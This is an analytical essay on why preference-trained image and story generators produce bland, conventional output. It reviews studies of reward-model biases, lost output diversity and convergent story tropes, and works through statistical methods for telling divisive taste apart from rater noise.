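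That is equivalent to a reward gap of at least 0.35, about three times P's deficit. If the same bias applied to fiction, an equally good but less familiar story would fall from 50% of the output to about 3% at $\beta = 0.1$.

In a broader check, the team compared five base models' probabilities with the labels in four preference datasets. The models assigned the preferred response a higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs. These results are weaker evidence about human preferences, because GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets and another came from mixed sources.

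Some of the $\alpha$ estimated from HelpSteer may be a reasonable preference for clear prose. Base models also give low probabilities to clumsy or muddled writing, and two equally correct answers can differ in clarity.

In a small test reported in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) collected 720 comparisons of four-line poems. They asked readers separately which poem was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred. Preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. The near-zero correlation suggests indifference to originality more than dislike of it. But if readers are indifferent to originality, training on their preferences won't reward a model for preserving it.

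Typicality bias also needn't track divisiveness. It would penalise an odd story that everyone enjoys, and it might spare a conventional one that splits its audience, as the film *Pearl Harbor* did.

### Style competes with other goals

Most language models have to do much more than write fiction. In *Why AI writing is mid* (Interconnects), Nathan Lambert, who has trained such models, argues that style suffers because developers balance it against helpfulness, clarity, honesty and other goals that are easier to measure. If style made up a tenth of a combined reward, a story that scored one point higher on style would gain only 0.1 overall, and a slightly less clear opening could cancel that gain.

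Lambert also blames the way developers gather feedback and train models. They tune for an average user, although users disagree about what good writing is. They often pay annotators per item, which rewards hurrying past prose that takes time to appreciate. They also train models to stay neutral on sensitive subjects, whereas he thinks the best writing has a clear opinion. He sees little commercial reason for this to change, since most of the money in AI is elsewhere.

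These are an insider's judgments, not measurements, but a remark by OpenAI's chief executive fits them. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, Altman said the company had put coding and reasoning ahead of writing in that model. He was describing how OpenAI spent its effort, though, and a model can write badly because its developer put too little effort into writing, even if its reward function handles style well.

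### Lost variety and lost divisiveness

"Bland" can mean that a generator keeps producing the same thing or that it avoids anything a reader might hate. These problems can occur separately, though people often treat them as one. A generator's outputs can become more alike while readers still disagree about each one, or they can stay varied but no longer divide readers.

Suppose 60% of readers love P instead of 40%, so that its reward is 0.60 above S's. At $\beta = 0.1$, training raises P's share of the output from 50% to 99.8%. The output loses nearly all its variety, yet almost every story is one that 40% of readers dislike.

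With the original scores, suppose the generator instead starts with 500 different stories like S and 500 like P, all equally likely. At $\beta = 0.05$, P-like stories fall from 50% of the output to 8.6%. The exponential of the entropy, a standard measure of variety, falls only from 1,000 to the equivalent of about 670 equally likely stories. Readers would still get hundreds of different stories, but most would be like S, which nobody minds.

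A developer may give up variety to get a stronger style. *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes the team at the image company Krea, who think tuning on "global" user preference is a mistake for aesthetics, although broad data help with anatomy and other things that have a right answer. They built a model around a particular taste with Black Forest Labs, which calls it "opinionated" in its announcement, *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*. Such a model could plausibly have a narrower range than its rivals and still divide viewers more.

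West and Potts's poetry contest doesn't settle whether the base model's poems were divisive. They inferred that readers' opinions of the poems varied a lot because the poems had the lowest median rank for preference but won one of four contests. The same result could arise if every reader agreed that the model had written one good poem and several bad ones.

### Other explanations for blandness

Safety training could make stories milder even without pooled preferences. If developers teach a model to avoid violence, despair or strong opinions, it may avoid them in fiction too. Guo and colleagues say that much of the earlier safety research labelled images as self-harm or violence only because they showed negative emotions. Harmless but divisive writing can help identify the cause, since a safety rule gives a model no reason to avoid a plotless story about a lighthouse. If training removes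 dark stories but leaves plotless ones, safety training is the likelier cause, but if both disappear, the cause is broader than safety training.

Narrow training data is a strong rival explanation for lost variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open language model Olmo 3 through each stage of its training. One version first learned to imitate answers from just two other models. On average across 15 tasks, this stage removed 62% of the starting model's variety in meaning, and preference training then removed another 4%. A second version, which learned from a broader set of examples, lost 38% at the imitation stage and 23% at the preference stage. A third group of models skipped both stages, was trained only with reinforcement learning, and kept 93% of the starting variety.

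So a model can lose most of its variety before anyone asks readers what they like. The comparison has some confounders. The broader version started from the narrow one after its imitation stage, so part of its apparent advantage is a recovery. The models that kept their variety had no reward for creative writing, so we can learn little from them about what a reward for taste would do. The study also did not measure whether readers disagreed about the outputs.

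Readers may also tire of one voice. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern's site, notes that preference training often makes a typical output look better, while the loss of variety shows only across many outputs. A story that seems charming to a newcomer could seem stale to someone who has read a hundred like it. To test for fatigue, researchers could show the same stories to new readers and to heavy users. If only the heavy users find them bland, the problem is repetition. If new readers also find them bland, fatigue can't be the whole explanation.

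To isolate the effect of pooling, a developer could train two copies of one generator with the same safety training, earlier data and $\beta$. One copy would use a reward fitted to everyone's choices, and the other a reward fitted only to the choices of readers who love P-like stories. A mixed panel would then rate the output of both, with a record of who gave each rating. If pooling is the main cause, the second copy should write far more stories that some of the panel love and others hate. If both copies stay mild, the cause is probably something they share. To test the effect of filtering, the developer could refit the pooled reward with the low-agreement pairs restored. To test the effect of typicality bias, they could subtract the estimated familiarity bonus from each score.

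## What do image and story models trained this way produce?

The most direct evidence comes from images, because several image generators exist both with and without extra tuning for general appeal. Guo and colleagues compared such versions by requesting deliberately unattractive pictures, which this tuning should discourage. The evidence on fiction is less direct. Some studies describe what story models write and others test how well reward models judge stories, but few connect the two.

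### Asking for an ugly picture

The team took 300 captions from COCO, a standard collection of described photographs. A language model rewrote each one to ask for the same scene with a few unattractive qualities, such as bad lighting, clashing colours or a bleak mood. Ten image generators then drew one picture from each original caption (the clean picture) and one from each rewritten caption (the rough picture). Another language model judged which picture better fitted the rewritten caption. Its judgments agreed strongly with human ones (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

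Reward models then had to pick the better-fitting picture, given the same rewritten captions:

| Model | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| BLIP-L (no preference tuning) | 97% |
| CLIP-L (no preference tuning) | 91% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| HPS (first version) | 84% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| MPS | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 38% |

BLIP-L and CLIP-L were trained only to match pictures with text, so their results show that even small models can interpret these requests. The paper's other figures imply that the rough picture was the right answer in roughly nine pairs out of ten, so a model that always picked the rougher picture would also do well. But on a measure that corrects for this imbalance, BLIP-L still scores 0.89 and HPSv3 scores 0.39, where 0.5 is chance. HPSv3 does worse than chance because it rewards polish more than a match to the caption. For a caption describing a noisy, badly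 lit image, HPSv3 gave the clean picture 11.56 and the rough one 0.17.

Pooling can't be the whole cause, because PickScore was also trained on many people's pooled choices and still got 85% right. HPSv3's developers partly filtered its training data for agreement, which may explain some of the gap, but the two models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The generators show a similar pattern. DanceFlux is a version of the open generator Flux Dev that its developers tuned to raise its HPSv2.1 score and its score for matching the prompt. On about 64% of the rewritten captions, its rough picture fitted the caption no better than its clean one. Guo and colleagues also measured how far a picture's HPSv3 score fell when the caption asked for ugliness. The average fall was 3.2 points for Flux Dev and 1.1 for DanceFlux. It was 4.4 for Flux Krea, which its makers tuned to their own taste, and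 9.4 for Google's Nano Banana.

The evidence from another pair of generators is weaker. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for general appeal with PickScore reduced the fall from 5.2 to 2.8 points, so its rough pictures became more polished. But the tuned version didn't fail to follow unusual requests significantly more often than the original did.

### Angry faces

The rewritten captions changed several qualities at once, so Guo and colleagues also ran a narrower test, in which they generated happy faces and edited them to look sad, angry or fearful while trying to leave everything else unchanged. When the caption described an angry face, HPSv3 picked the angry version over the happy one only 19% of the time. It was right 32% of the time for fear and 44% for sadness, compared with 79% and 95% for BLIP-L. In one set of faces on their conference poster, the happy version scored 14.6 and the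 fearful one 10.6.

The bias also appeared in the generator. The team wrote 30 neutral prompts, added each of four emotions to them, and used BLIP to score how well the generated faces showed the emotion. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happy faces but 0.27 for angry ones, while Flux Dev scored about 0.5 for all four emotions. Earlier research had found that image generators tend towards negative content, so not all generators share this bias.

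The poster also compares DanceFlux and Flux Krea on socially critical subjects, such as war, pollution and censorship. DanceFlux made these scenes look more polished and, in the team's view, removed the criticism, while Flux Krea kept it. HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's picture higher in all 20 pairs. Many people might prefer DanceFlux's pictures too, but a user who asked for an anti-war picture probably wouldn't.

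### Scoring real art

HPSv3 also gives many human works lower scores than machine-made pictures. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* gets 5.23 and Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* gets 1.73, whereas polished AI images typically get 10 to 15. About 10,000 paintings from LAPIS, a dataset of artworks with individual viewers' ratings, average 5.86. That would have put them tenth out of 12 on HPSv3's leaderboard in August 2025, below most modern generators. The ranking is rough because the paintings and the generated pictures have different captions. BLIP scored the match between the paintings and their captions as almost perfect, so a poor match doesn't explain the low scores.

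The paper's test on photographs controls for content better. Guo and colleagues found 2,928 photographs with effects that appeared deliberate, such as blur or heavy grain. They used an image generator to make a clean version of each scene from a caption that left out the effect, then scored both images against a caption that specified it. HPSv3 scored the clean version 5.9 points higher on average, and 13.2 points higher when the effect was the look of degraded film.

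A separate audit found similar preferences in an older scorer. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which learned from averaged ratings and scores a picture without reading a caption. Most of those ratings came from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. The team ran the predictor on 81,444 works from the online art encyclopedia WikiArt and counted how many scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for "high quality":

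| Works | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 5.97 | 539 of 4,602 |
| Realism | 5.87 | 634 of 10,733 |
| Cubism | 5.50 | 12 of 2,235 |
| Abstract paintings | 4.94 | 0 of 4,968 |
| Édouard Cortès | 7.09 | 208 of 214 |
| Pablo Picasso | 5.51 | 1 of 762 |
| Salvador Dalí | 5.17 | 0 of 479 |

Cortès painted pretty Paris street scenes. No abstract painting reached a score of 6. On 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, the predictor also gave low scores to most sculpture, armour and ancient objects. Taylor and colleagues suggest that this is partly because it gives higher scores to flat, figurative pictures, so the museum scores reflect a work's medium as well as aesthetic preference.

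Developers used this predictor to choose the pictures that trained early versions of Stable Diffusion. A generator can therefore become biased toward a narrow range of pictures before anyone tunes it with a reward model, and comparing versions with and without tuning would not measure that part of the effect.

Some evidence suggests that abstract art divides people. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, modelled the individual ratings in LAPIS and found that viewers' preferences vary continuously along a line from abstract to figurative. On that line, 28% of viewers leaned the opposite way from the population as a whole, so an average rating gets the direction of their preference wrong. The share was much smaller when a different group judged the same artworks, so it depends on the raters as well as the art.

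### Is a conventional default wrong?

Guo and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the unattractive qualities they consider are technical flaws, which a reward model should penalise. They reply that only low clarity could count as a flaw, and that photographers often use it on purpose to convey movement or mood. The photograph test supports this reply, although it relied on language models rather than the photographers to identify which effects were deliberate.

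The second objection is that pleasing the majority is a practical default. The team replies that developers shouldn't sacrifice minority tastes to the majority's, and that overriding an explicit request also leads users to think they wanted the wrong thing. They call this "reversed alignment" because the users adapt to the model. They also point out that Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image can make both conventionally attractive and deliberately ugly pictures.

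That last point is the most persuasive, since it shows that a developer can keep the attractive default and still honour unusual requests. But it doesn't settle what the default should be, because the main experiments test prompts that spell out the unusual quality. Someone who asks only for "a ship in a storm" hasn't said whether the picture should be pretty or frightening, so the default determines which they get.

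### The lighthouse keeper

Story models tend to make the same choices when given an open-ended request. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by sending five versions of the request "Write a story" 1,000 times each to each of four current models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI. At least one of the same 11 words appears in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse appears in 51.2%, a keeper in 48.1% and someone called Elias in 26.5%. More than half of the stories by Anthropic's Claude have the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

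The name "Elias" occurs about 2,400 times per million words in the generated stories, compared with 2.7 times per million in a collection of contemporary novels. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), which covers 19 models, found that Google's Gemini Flash Lite uses "Elias" across languages, while Google's Gemma uses its own distinctive name in only one language.

To look for the source, Hamilton and Mimno searched the public training data of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's model. The 11 words are rare in the web text from which it first learned. They are more common in the stories used for post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, and their share rises from stage to stage:

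| Post-training stage | Stories | Contain one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Learning from preferred and rejected answers | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

This points towards the preference data but is far from proof. The words appear in only 8% of the stories in that data, and Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency alone can't explain why these words dominate the output. They also counted words only in the preferred answer of each pair. Preference training responds to the difference between the two answers, so if lighthouses were just as common in the rejected answers, the pairs wouldn't directly train the model to write about them. Counting the words in the rejected answers would be an easy test of this.

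The name "Elias" is also hard to reconcile with the theory that raters favour familiar text. It is rare in the web data, and a model trained on such raters' preferences might be expected to choose a name like James or Sarah. The theory could still be right if the rest of the story is conventional enough to outweigh an unusual name. Hamilton and Mimno suggest another explanation but don't test it. Many of the other post-training stories contain adult material or copyrighted characters, and training may steer the model away from those and towards the safest stories left. This could happen even if readers didn't disagree about anything.

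These results show a loss of variety, but they don't show that the stories divide readers less, since a story about a lighthouse keeper could still split its readers. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring caution. It finds that when the genre is specified, generated stories complete a character's arc by the end more often than human stories do, and it interprets this as playing it safe. But it doesn't test whether stories that leave the arc incomplete divide readers more.

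### Can reward models recognise good fiction?

Tuning a generator on a reward model's scores won't reliably improve its stories if the reward model can't recognise good writing. Two benchmarks give very different estimates of how well reward models do this.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team and the research group M-A-P, introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of machine-written pieces in English and Chinese. The team screened out pieces with serious errors and pairs with large differences in length, so that the winner and loser would differ mainly in creativity, style and emotional effect. Four standard single-score reward models picked the winner only 52.7% of the time on average. By contrast, the reward model that Fein and colleagues trained on Reddit stories reached 78% on their own test, LitBench.

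The most obvious difference is how the models were trained. Fein and colleagues trained their model on votes from the same forum that supplied the test, so it could learn that forum's taste. WritingPreferenceBench tests ready-made reward models, and one of the four, Nvidia's AceMath, is designed to grade mathematics.

But training is only part of the explanation. The general-purpose chatbots had no special training for either test, and the best scored 73% on LitBench. On WritingPreferenceBench, 14 chatbots averaged 53.9%, and the best scored 68.7% on the English pairs. So the pairs in WritingPreferenceBench must be harder, or their labels less reliable, or both.

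The pairs in WritingPreferenceBench are probably harder to judge than those of Fein and colleagues. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of their own pairs, they found many of the losing stories dry and some too confusing to finish. WritingPreferenceBench removes some weak pieces before the comparison.

WritingPreferenceBench's labels may also be less reliable when readers are divided. A LitBench winner needs a clear lead in upvotes, but in WritingPreferenceBench two of three annotators can decide a pair if the scores differ enough. If three random readers voted on Story S and Story P, S would win 54% of the time and P 46%. Even a perfect reward model couldn't get more than 54% of such labels right. Nobody has measured how many of the benchmark's pairs divide readers this evenly.

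The 52.7% figure also needs some caution, because the English results for two of the four standard models are identical in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The paper contrasts the standard models with generative reward models, whose accuracy it gives as 81.8%, but that is the best model's English result. The three generative models average about 65% across both languages.

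So ready-made reward models may give a story generator little useful guidance about style, but that doesn't mean they favour bland stories. LitBench offers some evidence that pooled votes don't always favour the mild choice. The winning stories often had a twist or surprising humour, and one combined dark themes with jokes that Fein and colleagues described as bordering on obscene.

### Predictable writers, less predictable judges

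Training could narrow a model's taste along with its prose. A developer who used such a model as a judge would then reward the predictability that training had produced. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this on two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, following each from its base model through imitation training and preference training. At each stage, the models wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

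The measure of a story's predictability is the average of $-\log p$ over its word fragments, where $p$ is the probability another model gave each fragment before seeing it. A lower average means a more predictable story. By this measure, training made OLMo-2's stories 7% to 9% more predictable and Zephyr's about 24% to 25%. Almost all the change came at the imitation stage, before the models learned from any preferences. This fits Karouzos and colleagues' finding that imitation can remove much of a model's variety.

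On the best estimate, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point when it was asked which story was better. These estimates are very uncertain because there were only ten prompts, but the statistical upper limit on the increase was about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

This is evidence against the simplest account, in which preference training teaches a model that predictable writing is better. It is weaker evidence about reward models, because the judges were small language models that answered a question, not models trained to output a reward. Each pair also contained stories from two different training stages, so the study couldn't separate a preference for unpredictable writing from a preference for writing from the later stage.

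When asked which text was more creative, both base models reliably picked a story over the same words in random order, but the trained models all lost this ability. One Zephyr model picked the scrambled text 87% of the time. A developer who used this model's creativity judgments to make stories less bland might end up rewarding nonsense.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried and failed to get one model to write pairs of good stories that differed only in predictability. Asking for an improbable story didn't make the result less predictable. Making the model choose less likely words did, but it also damaged some stories. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, hasn't existed for centuries. Picking the least predictable of the ordinary stories also selected some broken ones.

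The two researchers rated eight pairs of stories without knowing which story in each pair was the more predictable one. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. The researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs. The sample is tiny and they were their own raters, but the problem is general. A reward model may give strange stories low scores because their plots are incoherent. An experiment can show a bias against distinctive work only if its strange stories are also coherent.

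### How people divide over the outputs

None of the experiments on ugly pictures, lighthouses or predictable prose measures whether the output is polarizing. Everyone may dislike a blurred, badly lit picture, and an unusual story may please nearly all its readers. Few studies of generated work collect many people's ratings of the same output and record who gave each rating.

The closest study is *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* by Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026). They generated 5,077 pictures with Flux 2 and Nano Banana, had about 15 people rate each one, and recorded who gave each rating. They then looked at pairs of pictures where viewers disagreed about which was better. For these pairs, a single score per picture must mispredict at least one viewer's preference. A model that also used information about the viewer correctly predicted 61% of these conflicting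 preferences for viewers in its training data and 55% for new viewers.

Those figures are modest, but they are above chance on pictures the model hadn't seen, so at least some of the disagreement reflects stable taste. But many of the preferences were slight. When the team ignored pairs that a viewer had rated almost equally, their model's overall accuracy for individual viewers rose from 66% to nearly 80%. They don't report how many pictures some viewers loved and others hated, but other researchers could make a rough estimate from the released data, which has about 15 ratings per picture.

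Maerten and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer pursues a pooled score. A language model repeatedly rewrote prompts to raise the picture's score, and viewers then compared the results:

| Picture | Preference score |
|---|---|
| Optimised for the viewer's own taste | 1065 |
| Optimised for another viewer's taste | 1038 |
| Not optimised | 1016 |
| Optimised for HPSv3 | 959 |
| Optimised for Q-Align, another general scorer | 922 |

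These are Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. On the usual scale, the gap between 1016 and 959 means that viewers would choose the original over the HPSv3 version about 58% of the time. But pictures optimised for someone else's taste also beat the original, so HPSv3 can't have done badly mainly because it failed to serve individuals. The team describes its pictures as oversaturated and generic, which suggests that the search exploited errors in the score. The study had only six viewers and 18 prompts, and the team changed the prompts without retraining the generator.

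Professional designers also disagree about generated work. In *TASTE* (2026), their rankings of AI-generated graphic designs had an agreement score of about 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The disagreement could reflect differences in taste, noise, or both.

For fiction, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, had 101 readers compare ten winning stories from a flash fiction competition with stories that GPT-4o wrote from the same premises. The readers enjoyed GPT-4o's story more in 67% of the comparisons. Among readers who defined kitsch as emotionally charged writing, 85% of votes named GPT-4o's story as kitschier, compared with 32% among readers who defined it as bad art. GPT-4o's stories still won on enjoyment in every group, with roughly 60% to 72% of the votes. These votes don't measure how strongly readers preferred a story, so the third that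 went to the human stories overall could have come from readers who adored them or from readers who barely preferred them.

Readers divide more clearly by literary training. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares the judgments of 28 readers trained in graduate writing programmes with those of 516 other college-educated readers. In one comparison, the trained readers favoured human over AI excerpts for writing quality by almost eight to one, while the general readers favoured the AI excerpts. Pooling all the readers with equal weight would largely hide the trained readers' preference, because the general readers outnumber them 18 to 1.

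The trained readers also agreed with each other far more, with a kappa of 0.41 for quality versus 0.08 among the general readers. A kappa that low could mean that the general readers had firm but opposing tastes, or that they chose almost at random.

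## Does disagreement between raters signal distinctive work, or noise?

A developer who wants to protect divisive works first has to find them, and the obvious place to look is among works whose ratings vary widely. The best-known evidence for this idea comes from *AVA* (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012), which describes a collection of about 255,000 photographs from DPChallenge, a website where photographers enter themed contests and score each other's entries from 1 to 10. Each photograph has between 78 and 549 scores, averaging 210. Among photographs with similar average scores, those with widely spread scores seemed more likely to be "edgy or subject to interpretation", while those with little spread tended to have conventional styles or subjects.

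### Photographs that split the voters

This finding rests on the researchers' own impressions of photographs with high and low variance. They report no definition of "unconventional", no independent judges and no count of how many photographs fit the pattern.

Their clearest example is an entry in a contest called "Faceless". Its average score was 5.46, with a standard deviation of 2.3, compared with about 1.4 for a typical photograph on the site. The comments suggest that many voters found it funny and others may have found it rude. The disagreement seems to reflect a real difference in taste, but it doesn't show that the photograph is original.

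Another result in the same paper makes the link to originality less convincing. Contests with no set theme produced unusually little disagreement, making up 11 of the 20 with the lowest average variance. If originality were the main cause of disagreement, one might expect more disagreement where photographers can enter anything. Murray and colleagues suggest that voters in themed contests also disagree about how well an entry fits the theme.

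A single bell curve describes most photographs' scores well, and a mixture of three fits only slightly better. If many photographs had divided voters into two camps, the mixture should have fitted much better. So a wide spread of scores on this site usually means a broad range of opinions rather than a love-hate split.

Later researchers have treated the impression as an established fact. In *NIMA*, Talebi and Milanfar (2017) trained a neural network to predict the whole distribution of a photograph's scores. They cite Murray and colleagues for the claim that unconventionality is directly related to the standard deviation of scores, and offer only a few example photographs of their own. Their network's predicted standard deviations correlated with the real ones at only 0.15 to 0.23, compared with 0.52 to 0.64 for the averages. Either the causes of the spread are mostly not visible in the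 photograph, or the network was bad at detecting them.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2017) used the same photographs in *Predicting Aesthetic Score Distribution through Cumulative Jensen-Shannon Divergence* but made nearly the opposite assumption. They treated a photograph's scores as unreliable when they departed from a bell curve, and gave them less weight in training. Under their formula, a photograph whose votes were split evenly between two scores would get 29% of the full weight.

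### Splitting a rating into its parts

Researchers can settle some of this by separating the taste that readers share from the taste that divides them. Let $x_{ijk}$ be the rating that reader $i$ gives work $j$ on occasion $k$:

$$x_{ijk} = \mu + w_j + r_i + (rw)_{ij} + e_{ijk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $w_j$ is the work's general appeal and $r_i$ is how generously the reader rates in general. The interaction, $(rw)_{ij}$, is how much more or less this reader likes this work than we would expect from $w_j$ and $r_i$. The last term, $e_{ijk}$, is rater noise.

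All readers of one work share the same $\mu$ and $w_j$, so the variance of that work's ratings is

$$\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_{rw}^2 + \sigma_e^2.$$

Ratings of the same work can differ because some readers are more generous than others, because readers' tastes differ, or because of noise. Differences in generosity add the same amount to the spread of every work's ratings. Separating taste from noise requires the same readers to rate the same works more than once.

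Even then, the interaction isn't perfectly clean, because it also absorbs differences in how much of the scale readers use.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used a method that Hönekopp had developed for judgments of faces. He counted the variance between works as shared taste and the interaction as private taste, and combined them in a "beholder index":

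$$bi = \frac{\sigma_{rw}^2}{\sigma_{rw}^2 + \sigma_w^2}.$$

An index of 0 means that all stable taste is shared, and 1 means that none of it is. Hönekopp proposed a second version that adds the reader term to private taste, in case a generous rater really enjoys everything more.

### How much of the disagreement is taste?

Leder and colleagues had 95 women, most of them psychology students in Vienna, rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces from 1 to 7, then do it again a week later. About half of them judged by their own taste, with these results:

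| Source of variance | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| The work or face (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Interaction (private taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Rater | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |

Small differences between the two sessions make up the rest. The beholder index was 0.74 for art and 0.36 for faces, so about three quarters of stable taste in abstract art was specific to the individual rater.

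The noise is still substantial. Shared taste doesn't contribute to the variance among ratings of a single artwork, and the interaction between rater and artwork makes up about 56% of that variance. The typical standard deviation within one session was about 1.55 points, and it would fall to 1.16 if individual taste were the only source of spread.

These shares also depend on how varied the works are. If the works are much alike, people have little to agree about, and private taste looks larger than it is. Leder and colleagues chose varied pictures for this reason. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* makes the same point about Hönekopp's original study of faces, in which about half of the stable variance in ratings was shared, but that share changed considerably with the variety of the faces.

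A simpler check is to compare how well people agree with each other and how well they agree with themselves later. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports both for judgments of how masculine or feminine and how dominant a face looks. With the figures from Leder and colleagues, the correlations are:

| Judgment | Between two people | Same person, later |
|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face | 0.79 | 0.87 |
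| Attractiveness of a face | 0.48–0.58 | 0.80 |
| Dominance of a face | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Liking for abstract art | 0.19–0.21 | 0.71 |

People rating abstract art hardly agree with each other, but they agree fairly well with their own earlier ratings (the bottom-right figure). That figure would be low too if the disagreement were mostly noise.

In *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture* (2018), Vessel, Maurer and colleagues found the same pattern across a wider range of pictures. People agreed much more about faces and natural landscapes than about paintings and architecture, but were about equally consistent with themselves in all four. In one task, participants didn't use a rating scale but pressed keys rapidly to keep a favourite picture on the screen (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, *Beautiful nature*, 2018). They again agreed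 most about faces, so differences in how people use a scale can't explain the result.

A developer could easily miss all this, because averages look reliable even when individuals disagree. If the correlation between two raters is $\rho$, the reliability of the average of $n$ raters is

$$\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.2$ and 48 raters, this comes to 0.92, which is what Leder and colleagues found for abstract art. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, two viewers' beauty ratings of a varied set of images correlated at only 0.40 on average, but the average ratings from two random halves of the viewers correlated at 0.976. So a pooled reward model can learn a very stable target and still predict individual viewers poorly.

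Asking raters what other people would like doesn't help much either. Leder and colleagues asked the other half of their participants to do this. For faces, this group's average ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the people who used their own taste, but for art it was only 0.64. The beholder index for art fell only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.68, so people apparently disagree about the public's taste in abstract art almost as much as they disagree about the art. The share of noise rose from 22.6% to 31.1%.

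### Limits of the scale and the sample

Most rating datasets have no repeat ratings, so researchers often fall back on the raw standard deviation. It can mislead them in two ways even before they ask what caused the spread.

A rating scale limits how far apart ratings can be. On a scale from 1 to 10, if a work's average is $m$, its largest possible standard deviation is

$$s_{\max} = \sqrt{(m-1)(10-m)},$$

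reached when every rating is a 1 or a 10. That is 4.5 at an average of 5.5 but only 2.8 at an average of 9. A ranking by raw spread therefore favours mid-scoring works by construction.

Real ratings rarely come near this limit, but the ends of the scale still reduce their spread. In *Status and consensus*, a study of film ratings on IMDb, Stroube and Waguespack (2024) find that the standard deviation falls by 0.23 for each extra point of average rating, after controlling for other features of the films. They think this is partly mechanical and partly real, since people seem more likely to disagree with the majority about a film that is generally loathed than about one generally loved.

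The relationship between a work's average rating and the spread of its ratings varies across datasets. On DPChallenge, ratings varied less for photographs with middling averages than for those averaging above 6.6 or below 4.5. Talebi and Milanfar found the most spread near the middle in a set of 1,162 phone photographs. No single correction will therefore work for every dataset, and it is safer to compare works with similar averages. Murray and colleagues compared photographs this way, so the limits of the scale don't explain their impression of the unconventional ones.

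The other problem is the number of raters. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the typical error in an estimated standard deviation, as a share of the true value, is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(n-1)}}.$$

The measured standard deviation is typically off by about 5% with 210 raters, but by about 35% with five. Suppose 1,000 stories are all equally divisive, with a true standard deviation of 1.43, and five people rate each one. About 50 of the stories will have a measured standard deviation above 2.2 by chance. A developer who picked those 50 as the most divisive would be wrong, because they are no more divisive than the rest. With 210 raters per story, the top 50 would start at only about 1.54.

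A small panel also misses small groups of fans. If 10% of readers love a story, a random panel of five will contain none of them 59% of the time. Wang and colleagues used panels of three to five annotators.

### Twelve stories and a middling score

Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026) studied disagreement about fiction directly in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write 12 stories of about 400 words, covering three subjects in four styles (surreal, clinical, melancholic and witty). Each of 115 readers read one story and rated its creativity from 1 to 7, then answered 11 detailed questions and rated its creativity again.

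Stories with higher average ratings had less spread, with a correlation between average and standard deviation of −0.71 for the first ratings and −0.74 for the second. Readers largely agreed about stories that averaged above 5.5 and disagreed more about those between 3.5 and 5.5. Sathya and colleagues conclude that a score around 4.5 often reflects polarization rather than mediocrity.

They are right that a middling average could mean either. But the limits of the scale would produce some negative correlation even if readers were equally divided about every story. Suppose readers' underlying opinions of each story follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, and each reader gives the nearest number from 1 to 7. The ratings then spread like this:

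| Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.46 |
| 5.8 | 1.22 |
| 6.4 | 0.91 |

The scale probably doesn't explain the whole result. Each story had only 8 to 11 readers, so the standard deviation of its ratings is typically off by about 24%, which is more than the drop between the first two rows. The scale alone would therefore usually produce a weaker correlation than −0.71. But with only 12 stories, the estimate is imprecise, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to −0.9.

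"Polarization" is also a stronger word than the data support. Sathya and colleagues infer it from the standard deviation alone, without checking whether readers formed two camps. Since each reader saw only one story, differences in how generously readers rate can't be separated from differences in taste or from noise.

The ratings also changed during the survey. After the detailed questions, the average creativity rating rose by 0.30 for the clinical stories and fell by 0.21 for the melancholic ones, although most people finished the whole survey in under five minutes.

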